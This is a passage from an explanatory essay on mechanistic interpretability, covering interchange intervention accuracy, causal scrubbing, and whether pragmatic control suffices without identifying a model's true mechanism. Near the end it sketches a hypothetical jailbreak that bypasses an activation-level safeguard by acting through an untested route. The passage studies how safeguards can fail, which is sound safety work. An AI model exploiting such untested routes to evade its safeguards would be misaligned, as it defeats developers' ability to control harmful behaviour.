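3. Work out what the algorithm would output on the base prompt if one or more variables took their values from the source prompt.
4. Copy the corresponding activations from the source run into the base run, and see whether the network gives that output.

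The share of swaps on which the two agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The test of the edited phase in Qwen2.5-Coder was similar, since it checked whether the next state followed the stated update rule.

The score depends heavily on which swaps the researcher includes. Asiaee describes tests that swap each variable independently with probability p, and notes that changing p changes the claim being tested. Suppose the network implements the parallel model, the researcher's hypothesis is the chain, and a₁ and a₂ are both 1 on the base prompt and 0 on the source prompt. The outputs of the two models differ only when she swaps both variables, so they match on 1 − p² of the tests. That is 99% if p is 0.1 and 75% if p is 0.5. If she swapped only one variable at a time, the wrong hypothesis would score 100%.

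Perfect interchange accuracy doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either, since 159 placements achieved it in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues note that interchange accuracy is only part of causal abstraction, which also requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. They think these stricter requirements could reduce the number of explanations, whereas preferring the simplest circuit did not leave only one in their experiments.

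*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis's claims about what does not affect a behaviour. Wherever the hypothesis implies that two prompts are interchangeable for some part of the model, the researcher replaces that part's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should persist when all these replacements are made together. The chain hypothesis implies that a₁ has no direct route to the output, so she can replace the value of a₁ that the output receives directly with its value from a random prompt, while part 2 still receives the original. B stays at 4 in a true chain, but falls to 2 in the parallel model whenever the random value is 0.

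Causal scrubbing cannot reject a hypothesis merely for including too much. A hypothesis that everything matters allows no replacements, so it always passes. A high score is therefore good evidence only when the hypothesis was specific enough that it could have failed.

### When control is enough

Some researchers reply that they don't need the full causal structure. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at useful interventions, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 version of the pragmatic approach from Nanda and others, in which researchers choose measurable tasks where success would help with a real goal, and judge a method by its results on those tasks. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' "illusion" in pragmatic terms. A direction that predicts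 and changes the output may be useful even if it doesn't accurately reflect the mechanism.

For some purposes this is right. Someone who wants to lower B by 2 on prompts like those tested can set a₁ to 0 without knowing whether the model is a chain. The same can be true of steering a chatbot's tone, if the developer can measure the tone of real responses, check for side effects and switch the steering off when it fails. The developer then needs evidence that covers the conditions of use, but that evidence doesn't have to single out a mechanism.

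The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose a developer holds a₁ at 0 to suppress a harmful behaviour, and a new jailbreak sets a₂ to 1 without acting through a₁. In the chain, B returns to 4 and the safeguard has no effect. In the parallel model, a₂ was already 1, so B stays at 2 and the safeguard keeps its full effect. The original test gave a shift of −2 in both models, so the developer could not have used it to predict whether the safeguard would hold.

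Joshi and colleagues' main answer to the pragmatic view is that success on a chosen task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that predict success on that task but failure elsewhere. As examples of such failures, they cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt and steering vectors that become unreliable on new kinds of text.

They also suggest that different uses require different degrees of identification. Steering may need only the right subspace, even if several related concepts share it, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from related knowledge. The most identification is needed for claims of absence, such as that a model can no longer produce some information or that no other route to a harmful behaviour exists. A successful intervention at one site is not enough to establish such a claim, because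 it does not rule out alternatives the developer has not tried.
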